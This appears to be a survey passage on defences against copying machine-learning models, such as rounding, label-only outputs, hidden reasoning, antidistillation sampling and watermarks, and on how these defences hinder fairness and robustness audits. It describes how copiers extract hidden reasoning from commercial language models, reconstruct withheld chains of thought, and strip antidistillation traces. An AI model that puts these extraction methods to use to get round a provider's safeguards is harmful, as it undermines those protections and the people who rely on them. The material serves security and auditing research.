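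## Withholding or altering the model's answers

Caps and account checks limit how many answers a copier can collect. A provider can also make each answer less useful, either by leaving out detail or by changing the content. This works equally well whether the copier uses one account or 24,000. But every customer gets the poorer answer unless the provider knows which customers are copiers.

### Rounding, and labels without scores

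The mildest measure is to round the probabilities. The lending model in the earlier example had b = 0.5, w1 = 2 and w2 = −1, and a copier could work out all three values from three answers. Rounding those answers more coarsely changes the result as follows.

| Decimals returned | Answers | b | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.622, 0.924, 0.378 | 0.498 | 2.000 | −0.996 |
| Two | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | 0.490 | 1.953 | −0.979 |
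| One | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.405 | 1.792 | −0.811 |

Even the copy in the last row is usable. It gives the applicant (1, 1) a probability of 0.80, and the true figure is 0.818, which the lender would report as 0.8.

Rounding means that a copier who wants the exact weights needs more queries. When the model rounds probabilities to one decimal, its answer jumps from 0.6 to 0.7 at the income where the true probability is 0.65. The log-odds there are 0.619, which gives the copier one equation for the weights. Repeated halving finds that income in about ten queries, so three such equations take about thirty queries instead of three, which is hardly a deterrent. Rounding is much more effective against attacks that need extreme precision, such as the algebraic attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which relied on 64-bit outputs.

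Most customers would not notice if a model's probabilities were rounded to two decimals instead of three. The rounding matters for rare events, because risks of 0.4% and 0.04% both become 0.00, and an insurer would want to charge different premiums for them.

A provider can go further and return only the decision. In the lending example, where the lender approves applicants with a probability above 50%, the copier can still search for the income at which refusal turns into approval. That income is −0.25 for applicants outside the group and 0.25 for those in it. These two numbers determine the line between approval and refusal, so the copy makes the same decision as the lender on every applicant. The copier can't recover the probabilities, because doubling all three secrets would change them without moving the line. Copying larger models from labels alone took Tramèr and colleagues up to 100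 times as many queries.

Withholding confidence scores hurts ordinary customers more than rounding them does. A broker who sees only "approve" can't tell an applicant scored at 51% from one scored at 99%, so the broker can't set a stricter threshold or pass borderline cases to a person.

### Removing token probabilities

For a language model, the equivalent step is to return the text without the probabilities of its tokens. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues explain that copiers value those probabilities because a full distribution carries information about the alternatives the model nearly chose, which the text omits. They add that providers once offered token probabilities widely, but many have since restricted them because of the extraction risk. Removing the probabilities also blocks the method Carlini and colleagues used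 to copy the last layer of two OpenAI models.

Developers used the same probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty. For example, a program that sorts customer complaints could send a message to a human whenever the model gave its chosen category a probability below 80%. Without probabilities, the developer has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. A hundred repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the developer pays for a hundred queries to approximate what one query used to return.

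### Random noise and prediction poisoning

A provider can also add random errors to the scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, an applicant whose true score is 0.52 has about a one in three chance of appearing below 0.5. A copier who repeats the query 100 times and averages the answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.005. The provider can prevent this by always returning the same error for the same applicant, but a surrogate trained on thousands of applicants still averages out errors that have no consistent direction. Random errors therefore harm copiers less than honest customers who query once.

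Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, chose the errors deliberately to mislead a surrogate. Training moves a surrogate in small steps. With the usual method, if the surrogate currently gives the probabilities p and the provider's answer is y, each step pushes the surrogate's scores in the direction y − p. The defence looks for a false answer y′ that stays close to the true one but turns that push as far as possible:

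maximise the angle between y′ − p and y − p, while the distance from y′ to y is at most ε

Suppose a lender's model can approve an applicant, refer the case to a person, or refuse, and its true probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. An untrained surrogate gives each outcome one third. The true answer pushes the three scores by +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. If the lender returns 0.46, 0.09 and 0.45 instead, the push becomes +0.13, −0.24 and +0.12. "Approve" still comes first, but the direction has turned by 82 degrees, and the surrogate now learns to raise the score for refusal when it should lower it. (The actual method makes this calculation for all the weights of a stand-in network, since the provider can't see the copier's.)

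The size of ε determines how much the defence harms each user. In this example, a customer who needs only the top label loses nothing, while one who relies on the scores sees a fairly safe applicant given a score near 50%. The copier can easily get around the defence by discarding the probabilities and training on the top labels. As long as the defence leaves those labels correct, it gives no more protection against such a copier than returning labels alone.

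### Altered text

A provider can alter text answers by rewording them, shortening them or adding mistakes. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine settings of such defences. The teacher, an open model called Qwen3-14B that stood in for a commercial one, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers and trained a fresh copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the result, so that only the defence varied.

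Two ratios summarise the outcome. Distillation effectiveness is the student's score with the defence divided by its score without it, so 1 means no protection. Distillation cost measures the harm to users as the share of its score that the teacher loses when the defence alters its answers. The table shows the undefended baseline and six of the nine settings.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Average cost to users |
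|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 5% of prompts | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Final answer only, no working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

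Most of the differences could be due to chance. The mathematics test has 500 problems, so its standard error is about two points, and the programming test has 164, so the rise from 91.5% to 93.9% is only four problems. Only one of the 27 results shows substantial protection. In that case, removing the working reduced the student's mathematics score by more than half. Jiang concludes that a reworded answer is still useful to a copier if its meaning is unchanged. Rewording also broke some of the teacher's programs, so paying customers got worse code while the provider gained almost no protection.

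The many values near 1 call for caution. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested the same student model on the same mathematics test before any training and got 71.2%, higher than the 67.8% it scored after Jiang's undefended distillation. The two teams may have marked the test differently, but the student may also have had no mathematics to learn from this teacher, in which case there was no transfer for a defence to prevent. Jiang also points out that the teacher and student come from the same family, which may make copying easier, and that the copier did not clean the data.

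When the defence returned only final answers, the teacher's score in mathematics fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang interprets as the harm to users from losing the reasoning. But the defence removes the working after the teacher has finished its answer, so a correct "42" should still be correct without the steps. The stripping probably often removed the answer too, or the marking software failed to find it. If so, the student trained on damaged answers, and its fall to 31.4% exaggerates how much leaving out the working hinders a copier. Zhang and colleagues saw a much smaller drop, from 71.2% to 61.0%, when they trained the same student on another model's answers without its reasoning.

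### Hidden reasoning

Commercial providers use a milder version of this defence, hiding the chain of thought but still returning an ordinary answer, which can contain worked steps. OpenAI and Anthropic also provide a summary of the reasoning. The user still benefits from the model's lengthy reasoning but can't check how it reached its answer. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a summary can add claims that were not in the original reasoning and obscure important steps.

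Users also pay for text they never see. Zhang and colleagues used the token counts that the API reports for billing to work out the length of the hidden reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The typical summary was about 592 tokens long, and the hidden reasoning was about four times as long.

Copiers have tried to make models reveal the reasoning that companies withhold. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026) describes activity that OpenAI detected in July, in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. To avoid storing a model's reasoning between requests, OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next one. Some operators tried to have a model turn these copies into readable text. Independent researchers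 had reported related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could not repeat their attacks after the companies responded.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports tests of the company's newer protections against automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, an article in the Spanish outlet OKDiario, which also says that six models carried out the attacks.

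These are OpenAI's own tests of its own product, and they compare a new model with new safeguards against an old model with old ones, so they don't isolate the effect of the safeguards. They also measure only the attacks that six models came up with. Still, a fall of this size would matter in practice. At a 54% success rate, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning, and at 0.2% they would yield 32. To collect 10,000 pieces, a copier would need about 5 million attempts at 0.2%, or 1.1 million at 0.9%, and would have to avoid a ban throughout. (This assumes that each success yields one complete piece, which the percentages alone don't establish.)

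GPT-6.2 protects its reasoning by tying each piece to the conversation that produced it. This protection has a drawback for some developers. If a customer's software rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, and the model has to continue without it.

### How much a copier loses without the reasoning

OpenAI also studied whether a model's exact reasoning is worth stealing. It trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, the other from what users normally see: final answers, summaries and the teacher's use of software tools. After this first stage of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on tests of cyber skills.

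The advantage largely disappeared after further training. OKDiario reports that the student with the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that the computing is what the student uses when answering. One possible explanation is that long reasoning teaches a student to think at length, which helps only if it has enough computing to do so. OpenAI nevertheless believes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of offensive cyber skills. Its results support this for copiers who skip the reinforcement learning or have enough computing for long answers, but not for copiers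 in general.

Copiers can also create a substitute for a model's hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues took an open model that shows its reasoning, summarised that reasoning, and trained another model to expand the summaries into full-length reasoning. They then applied this second model to the summaries and answers of GPT-5.4 mini. The expanded text need not match what GPT-5.4 mini wrote, as long as a student model can learn from it.

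A student based on Meta's Llama scored 52.4% in mathematics after training on this synthetic reasoning, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers alone. The expanding model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model, so some of the gain may come from R1's skill rather than OpenAI's. But a further experiment, in which the expanding model learned from a much weaker reasoner, suggests that the answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini also contributed. A Qwen student trained on that expanding model's output scored 31.6% on a set of hard science and mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% for a student trained directly on the weak model's reasoning.

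Withholding the summary as well may not help much. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed R1's reasoning, which they could check against the original, the overlap in wording was 52.8 out of 100 with a summary and 49.0 without one, though they think these figures understate how much the summary improves the quality of the steps.

A copier may not need the teacher model's reasoning for tasks that consist of actions. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained student models on a teacher's actions and left the place for reasoning empty. This raised a small Qwen model's score on AppWorld, which tests how well a model operates simulated apps, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. When the teacher was GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, training on its visible outputs and official summaries raised the same student's score from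 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on a test of repairing real software.

Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to make copying harder without preventing it. The copier must do extra work and probably ends up with a somewhat worse student model, at least on some tasks. A provider that wants to hinder copying further has to put less in the summaries, which users rely on to see what the model did.

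### Reasoning that teaches badly

Antidistillation tries to let users read the reasoning while making it poor training material. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, acts each time the model chooses a token. It keeps a small stand-in student and estimates, for every candidate token t, how much training on t would worsen that student. If Δ(t) is this estimate and p(t) the model's normal probability, the new probability at the standard setting is

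p′(t) ∝ p(t) · e^(λΔ(t))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. If a good token has a probability of 0.7 and a harmful one 0.3, and λΔ is 0 for the good token and 1 for the harmful one, the harmful token's share rises to 0.54. With λ at 0, nothing changes.

The method makes the teacher's answers considerably worse for users. Libon and colleagues report that, on school-level mathematics problems, it lowers the student's accuracy by roughly 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Few customers would accept such a loss. Hartman and colleagues add that the altered text often contains nonsense words and gets stuck in loops. They also found that DOGe, a defence that retrains the teacher's last layer, produces reasoning that changes topic abruptly or restates the same point. A copier who can recognise such passages can discard them or ask again.

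Libon and colleagues tested how much this matters. They argue that a claim about a defence means little unless we know how many queries the copier can send, how many different prompts the copier has, and what the interface allows. For example, some interfaces let a customer supply the opening words of an answer. DeepSeek permits this, but Anthropic stopped permitting it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

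The test reproduced the original experiment on antidistillation sampling, with the same models and 5,231 mathematics problems. The copier had no additional queries and no knowledge of the defence, and only deleted repetitive passages before training. This alone raised the student's accuracy significantly above the level in the original evaluation, at every strength of the defence that left the teacher reasonably accurate. The experiment covers one defence and one small student, so it doesn't prove that other defences would fail in the same way. But deleting repetitions is about the least a competent copier would do, and most published evaluations had assumed a copier who doesn't do it.

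Hartman and colleagues designed a less conspicuous defence, which removes whole sentences from the model's chain of reasoning after the model has finished. Some sentences, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", have an unusually strong influence on the rest of the reasoning. The method finds them by identifying which earlier sentences the model repeatedly attends to. It deletes planning, doubt and self-checking first, because these steer the reasoning without adding facts or calculations, and it does not change the final answer.

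The idea depends on students picking up the same influential sentences as their teacher. To check this, Hartman and colleagues compared how a teacher and a student ranked the sentences in 128 pieces of mathematical reasoning. The correlation was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 after, a modest rise from an already high level. They report that the deletions consistently hindered students across two teachers, four students and three sets of problems, and that the text still read naturally. But the deleted sentences are the ones in which the model expresses doubt or corrects itself, so a reader may think the model was surer of its answer than it was.

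### A common test for different kinds of defence

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compare defences that researchers had previously tested under different conditions. Their benchmark covers six ways of copying a language model and ten defences. Three of the defences, including PRADA, look for suspicious queries. Three are antidistillation methods, including antidistillation sampling and DOGe. Another three give answers a hidden signal that may later show up in a copy, and one compares finished models to check whether one derives from the other.

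To test the defences, the team used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as the original and one with 7 billion as the surrogate, with a standard budget of 1,000 queries. For each antidistillation method, they trained one surrogate on clean answers and another on altered answers to the same queries, then compared the surrogates' skill and their agreement with the original. They did not combine the results into an overall score because some defences aim to detect copying and others to make the copy worse.

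They found that a defence's effectiveness varied with the method of copying, and that even the ranking of the copying methods depended on the measure used. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The benchmark is itself limited by its budget of 1,000 queries, which is a tenth of the size of Jiang's training set and tiny beside the campaigns that Anthropic has alleged, though the team varied the budget up to 10,000 when comparing four of the copying methods.

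### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. It doesn't prevent copying, but it can help a provider prove afterwards that somebody trained a model on its answers. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the provider makes tokens from the favoured half slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count how many of the T tokens in a text, say g, come from that half:

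z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

The z-score measures how far the number of tokens from the favoured half of the vocabulary is above the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. In ordinary text, it stays near 0. If 600 of 1,000 tokens come from the favoured half, z is 6.3, which chance would produce less than once in a billion texts. A student model trained on such text may inherit a weaker version of the preference. If 52% of its tokens come from the favoured half, 1,000 tokens give a z of only 1.3, which is too low to show copying, but 100,000 tokens give 12.6. The provider therefore needs a lot of text from the suspected copy.

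Ordinary users lose very little, since a good watermark only slightly shifts the choice between acceptable words. A copier can still train a full-quality student model, but would find it harder to deny having done so. Watermarks could be valuable in disputes like the one over Kimi K3, where outside researchers complained about the lack of evidence. They would not be conclusive, because people post chatbots' answers all over the web, and a laboratory could pick up watermarked text there without querying the provider.

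Copiers can also try to remove the pattern by rewording the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tested this by training new surrogates on answers that had been automatically paraphrased or translated into French and back. They found that weakening the signal can also make the surrogate less capable and less faithful to the original model.

### Altering answers only for suspects

A provider that could identify copiers could spoil only their answers and leave everyone else's intact. The joint advisory of September 2026 by the NSA, CISA and FBI calls on American AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that copiers gain less from their campaigns. It also recommends better detection and more sharing of information between companies.

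The same agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures, so an alteration must be subtle enough to pass those checks but strong enough to harm the student. The experiments above suggest that this is difficult. Jiang's student did about as well in mathematics when 30% of its prompts came with wrong answers, and a simple filter can catch the traces left by the cruder antidistillation methods. The sentence deletions by Hartman and colleagues may come closer, but nobody has shown that they would work against a well-funded laboratory.

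According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company's servers silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions. A model trained on records of those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures probably won't be enough, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, because the incentives to distil would remain. It also argues that governments might need broader policy tools.

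The effect on customers depends on whether the provider suspects the right people. An honest customer whose request is refused at least gets an error message and can complain, but one who gets subtly altered answers has no reason to think anything is wrong and may keep using them.

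## What tests for bias and robustness need, and what the defences take away

A defence against copying harms a tester only if it removes something the test needs. An auditor can measure a parity gap from yes-or-no answers alone, but needs thousands of them. Someone checking a model's probabilities needs to see them, and no number of yes-or-no answers will fully replace them.

### Measuring a parity gap

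Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of men and 45% of women. An auditor who queries it about 100 of each could easily find, by chance, that it approves 47 of the men and 49 of the women.

Auditors usually fix two error rates in advance. A significance level of 5% means that the test will wrongly report a gap 5% of the time if the model approves both groups equally often. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real gap of the assumed size 80% of the time. With approval rates p1 and p2 and n applicants in each group, the standard error of the measured gap is

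√([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

At the 5% level, the auditor reports a gap only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, which makes 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives roughly 7.85, so

n = 7.85 [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / gap²

The formula gives about 1,560 applicants per group, or 3,120 queries in total, for telling 50% from 45%. Because it divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps take many more queries to detect. Telling 50% from 49% takes about 39,000 queries per group.

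If the provider closes the account after 400 queries per group, the same formula gives the auditor only a 29% chance of detecting the five-point gap. The provider could still quote a finding of "no significant bias" from that audit, but it would be very weak evidence that the gap doesn't exist.

Many audits also need to check combinations of characteristics, since a model may treat women and older people acceptably on average but older women badly. Two sexes, two age bands and two ethnic groups make eight subgroups, which take about 12,500 queries to test. They also make 28 pairs to compare, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, the usual cautious choice, divides the 5% by 28, which doubles the total to about 25,000 queries.

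Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, give the general rule that the number of queries per group grows with 1/error², and the total grows with the number of groups. They consider this too many queries for many realistic audits, and note that the resulting figure doesn't show where in the population the bias arises. But the number of queries does not depend on the model's complexity, so testing for a five-point gap takes 3,120 queries for a model of any size.

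Copying, by contrast, generally takes more queries for larger models. The 3,120 queries in this simple parity audit are 76 times as many as Tramèr and colleagues used, on average, to copy each of their logistic regressions. But for a large image classifier or a language model, a provider could in principle allow tens of thousands of queries for an audit and still hinder someone who needs millions to copy the model.

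### Rare failures, variable answers and deliberate searches

Some defects are too rare to show up as a difference between percentages. A chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose once in many thousands of conversations. If it fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is 3, which gives the "rule of three":

n = 3 / r

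Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 realistic queries without a failure. A model whose true rate is half that limit, 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. After one failure, the tester needs about 47,000 queries in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

Language models add another source of uncertainty because they choose words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently each time. An auditor estimating a group's average learns more by asking about a new applicant than by asking about the same one again. But finding out how the model treats one applicant requires repeated queries. If changing the name on a CV lowers the chance that the model recommends it from 60% to 50%, detecting the difference takes about 385 repetitions of each version, or 770 queries for one CV.

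A tester can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. The model should then always choose the most likely word. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caution that temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, and two of the services they used added variation the researchers could not control. The setting can also hide a real difference, because a model that gives "yes" a 60% probability for one name and 55% for another will answer "yes" for both.

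To test for fragility, the tester starts with an input that the model handles correctly and searches for the smallest change that makes it fail. If the model returns scores, the tester can change each feature slightly, see which changes lower the right answer's score, and move the input in that direction. This simple method takes 51 queries per step for a lending model with fifty features, and 3,073 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. Better methods use fewer, but every step still depends on earlier answers, so the tester can't send all the queries in one batch.

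*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes red teaming, which looks for the worst cases, from auditing, which estimates a defined property of the system. Successful red teaming proves that a failure exists but doesn't measure how common it is, so a tester who wants to know both has to pay for both kinds of test.

### Query counts in real audits

The best-known audit of commercial face analysis was quite small. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) sent photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which classified each face as male or female. The services' error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% on darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

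Detecting a gap as large as IBM's, 34.7% against 0.3%, requires only about 15 photographs per group by the formula above, and the smallest group had about 270. But the collection was too small to detect subtler differences reliably. Microsoft's service misclassified 1.7% of lighter-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would require about 450 photographs of each group, and the collection had roughly 300 of the women and 385 of the men. These systems date from 2017, so their error rates are out of date, but the same sample-size calculation still applies.

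Recent audits of language models look for much smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should advance to a phone interview. The race test used 48,048 queries per model, and a similar gender test on thirteen of the models used another 96,096.

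The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment with human recruiters at large American firms that found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. The five-point gap in the lending example is larger than all of these, so it would be easier for an auditor to detect.

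Pairing made these small gaps easier to detect. When two applications differ only in the name, only the pairs that receive different answers affect the measured gap. If D is the share of such pairs, detecting a gap takes roughly 7.85 D / gap² pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to 5.8% of pairs, so about 1,000 pairs (2,000 queries) would have been enough to detect its 2.12-point gap. Two unrelated samples with approval rates near 50% would have taken about 17,500 queries. With 24,024 pairs per model, the team could detect gaps of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points in the newer models.

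Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, again varying only names. None of the 36 differences they had planned to test remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also tried to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places in a ranking, a figure from earlier research on charitable aid. In hiring, they could rule it out only after adding 12,000 more candidate entries. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067.

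Vohra and Ravikiran's study also shows why the cheapest design may not work. When they asked models to rank one application under four different names, the result was a tie every time. To get useful rankings, they had to mix in applications of varying quality. They also had to balance the order of the candidates, because those listed first ranked about 0.11 places higher.

| Audit | Queries per model or service | Total queries | Time for one model at 100 queries a day |
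|---|---|---|---|
| Buolamwini and Gebru | 1,270 | 3,810 | 13 days |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | About 8,100 | 40,726 | 81 days |
| Gao and colleagues, race and gender | 144,144 | About 1.9 million | Nearly 4 years |

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similarly large audit of hiring and salary recommendations, which used over 750,000 prompts.

### When a cap slows the test

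At 100 queries a day, the two-group test for a five-point gap takes a month and the eight-subgroup test takes four months. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes ten months. With the simple method above, each step of a fragility search on the small photograph takes a month.

These delays are more than an inconvenience because providers update their models, sometimes without telling anyone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm changed without notice. If a lender removes a five-point gap halfway through an audit, the pooled result will be about 2.5 points, which is wrong for both the old model and the new one.

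An update can also make an audit show a gap that doesn't exist. If the auditor tests all the men in the first fortnight and all the women in the second, and an update in between makes the lender five points more generous to everyone, the audit will show a five-point advantage for women. Alternating between the groups prevents this error but doesn't shorten the audit.

A replacement model may behave quite differently from the one the auditor tested, so the audit may be a poor guide to it. In the hiring study, OpenAI's models went from a 2.12-point gap favouring White names in 2023 to a 0.61-point gap favouring Black names in 2024, and then to no detectable gap in 2026.

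*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) proposes choosing audit queries that can also certify later versions of the model, provided those versions give the same answers. Ajarra and Basu object that agreement on a large set of queries could be a much stricter requirement than keeping the parity gap unchanged. A provider might have to leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged to keep its certificate, even if the update had nothing to do with fairness.

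The cap of 100 a day is only an illustration, and well-funded teams can often send far more queries. Gao and colleagues completed nearly two million through commercial platforms, so rate limits don't always stop large audits of language models. Still, Hartmann and colleagues list rate limits, query costs and legal limits on data collection among the reasons comprehensive audits are often infeasible. Tighter caps on accounts that a provider already suspects would be a more serious obstacle.

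### Answers without scores

Withholding scores does almost no harm to the basic parity test, which only compares how often each group receives a favourable decision. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and used another neural network to estimate the parity gap in each. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 generally cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough. Revealing scores and the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were artificial models with five features, but the result makes sense because the parity gap depends only on the outputs.

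Calibration tests become impossible when a defence withholds the model's scores. A lending model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the applicants given an 80% chance of repaying do repay. If 90% of the women with that score repay but only 80% of the men, the model underrates women. An auditor needs both the scores and the repayment records to discover this.

An auditor who sees only labels can also test only the threshold that the provider chose. A lender might approve men and women equally often with a threshold of 50% but not with one of 70%. Buolamwini and Gebru ran into this problem in 2017. Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", so nobody outside the companies could work out how the errors would change with a different threshold. IBM also returned a confidence value, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned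 women. This was further evidence of unequal treatment, of a kind that the other two services didn't provide.

Hartmann and colleagues studied a measure of bias based on the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. For a model that scores comments for toxicity, the AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Comparing the AUC for comments about two social groups shows whether the model ranks one group's comments less accurately. Ordinary balanced sampling and a method that chooses its queries adaptively both need the model's scores to make this comparison. On a deliberately biased model, balanced sampling took 5,956 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, and the adaptive method took 144.

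For language models, token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In the example of the CV whose chance of a "yes" fell from 60% to 50%, an auditor without probabilities needed 770 queries, but two would be enough if the API returned that probability. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, which measures how improbable each possible answer is under the model.

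Some testers have had to change what they measure. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) examines whether software agents base their actions on information they should ignore. Its main test needs the probability of a specified action, which open models provide. The closed services it tried did not provide this, and several refused requests for probabilities or returned no usable ones. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fallback was to ask whether a proposed action was justified and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The paper states that this is not equivalent to the main test.

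However, a provider can support this kind of work without revealing every token's probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a measure that used the probabilities of all possible tokens with one that used only the 20 likeliest, the typical limit on a commercial API. Their AUCs differed by less than 0.0001, because "yes" and "no" were nearly always among the 20. For tests of short verdicts, a truncated list can be as good as the full one, and the serious loss comes when the provider removes the list altogether.

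### Random errors in the answers

Suppose a provider protects its model by flipping 10% of its yes-or-no answers at random. If the true approval rate is p, the auditor will observe

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If a defence flips 10% of the answers, a group with a 50% approval rate still appears at 50%, but a group with a 45% rate appears at 46%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, so detecting it takes about 2,445 queries per group instead of 1,560, roughly 56% more. In general, flipping a share f of the answers multiplies the gap by 1 − 2f. At 30%, only two of the five points remain, and the auditor needs about six times as many queries as with no flipping.

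An auditor who knows the flipping rate f can divide the measured gap by 1 − 2f to recover the true one. Without it, the auditor will report too small a gap, and collecting more data will only make the wrong figure more precise. If the provider draws new errors for every query, the auditor can estimate f by asking each question twice. At a flipping rate of 10%, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time, provided the model itself is consistent. This check fails if the provider always returns the same error for the same applicant.

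The correction also assumes that the errors affect both groups equally. If a model approves 30% of each group but the defence flips a random 10% of answers for only one, that group's approval rate will appear to be 34%, and the defence will have created the four-point gap. A provider could cause this without intending to discriminate if it altered answers mainly for unusual inputs and one group was less common in its data.

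Flipping answers harms tests for rare failures far more. If a defence randomly flips 10% of the answers from a classifier that fails once in 10,000, then 30,000 queries would return about 3,000 false failures and three real ones. The tester would need about 110 million queries to distinguish the resulting 10.008% failure rate from the 10% that flipping alone would produce, even if they knew the flipping rate exactly.

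The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* warns that altered outputs can make a model worse for legitimate users, and recommends measuring this harm along with the protection. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the effect on auditors. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, flipping 10% of the answers lowers accuracy to 82%. The same noise shrinks the measured parity gap by a fifth and makes the rare-failure test unworkable.

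A lender is unlikely to flip answers for everyone, because it would then randomly refuse good borrowers and lend to bad ones. Altering answers only for suspected copiers makes much more commercial sense.

### Answers altered for particular accounts

If a provider mistakes an auditor for someone copying its model and alters the answers to that account, the audit measures a system that ordinary customers never use. Random errors would make the parity gap look too small, but they can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 2% of cases, and the provider substitutes wrong answers for 5% of a suspect's prompts. The auditor will find an error rate of about 6.9%, which could damage the provider's reputation.

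A provider could also alter answers deliberately to pass an audit, a practice called fairwashing. Godinot and colleagues calculated how little this takes. If an audit tolerates a gap of up to ε, the true gap is d, and the smaller group contains n_min people, the provider must change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers. For an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, hiding one percentage point of disparity above the limit takes only two changed answers.

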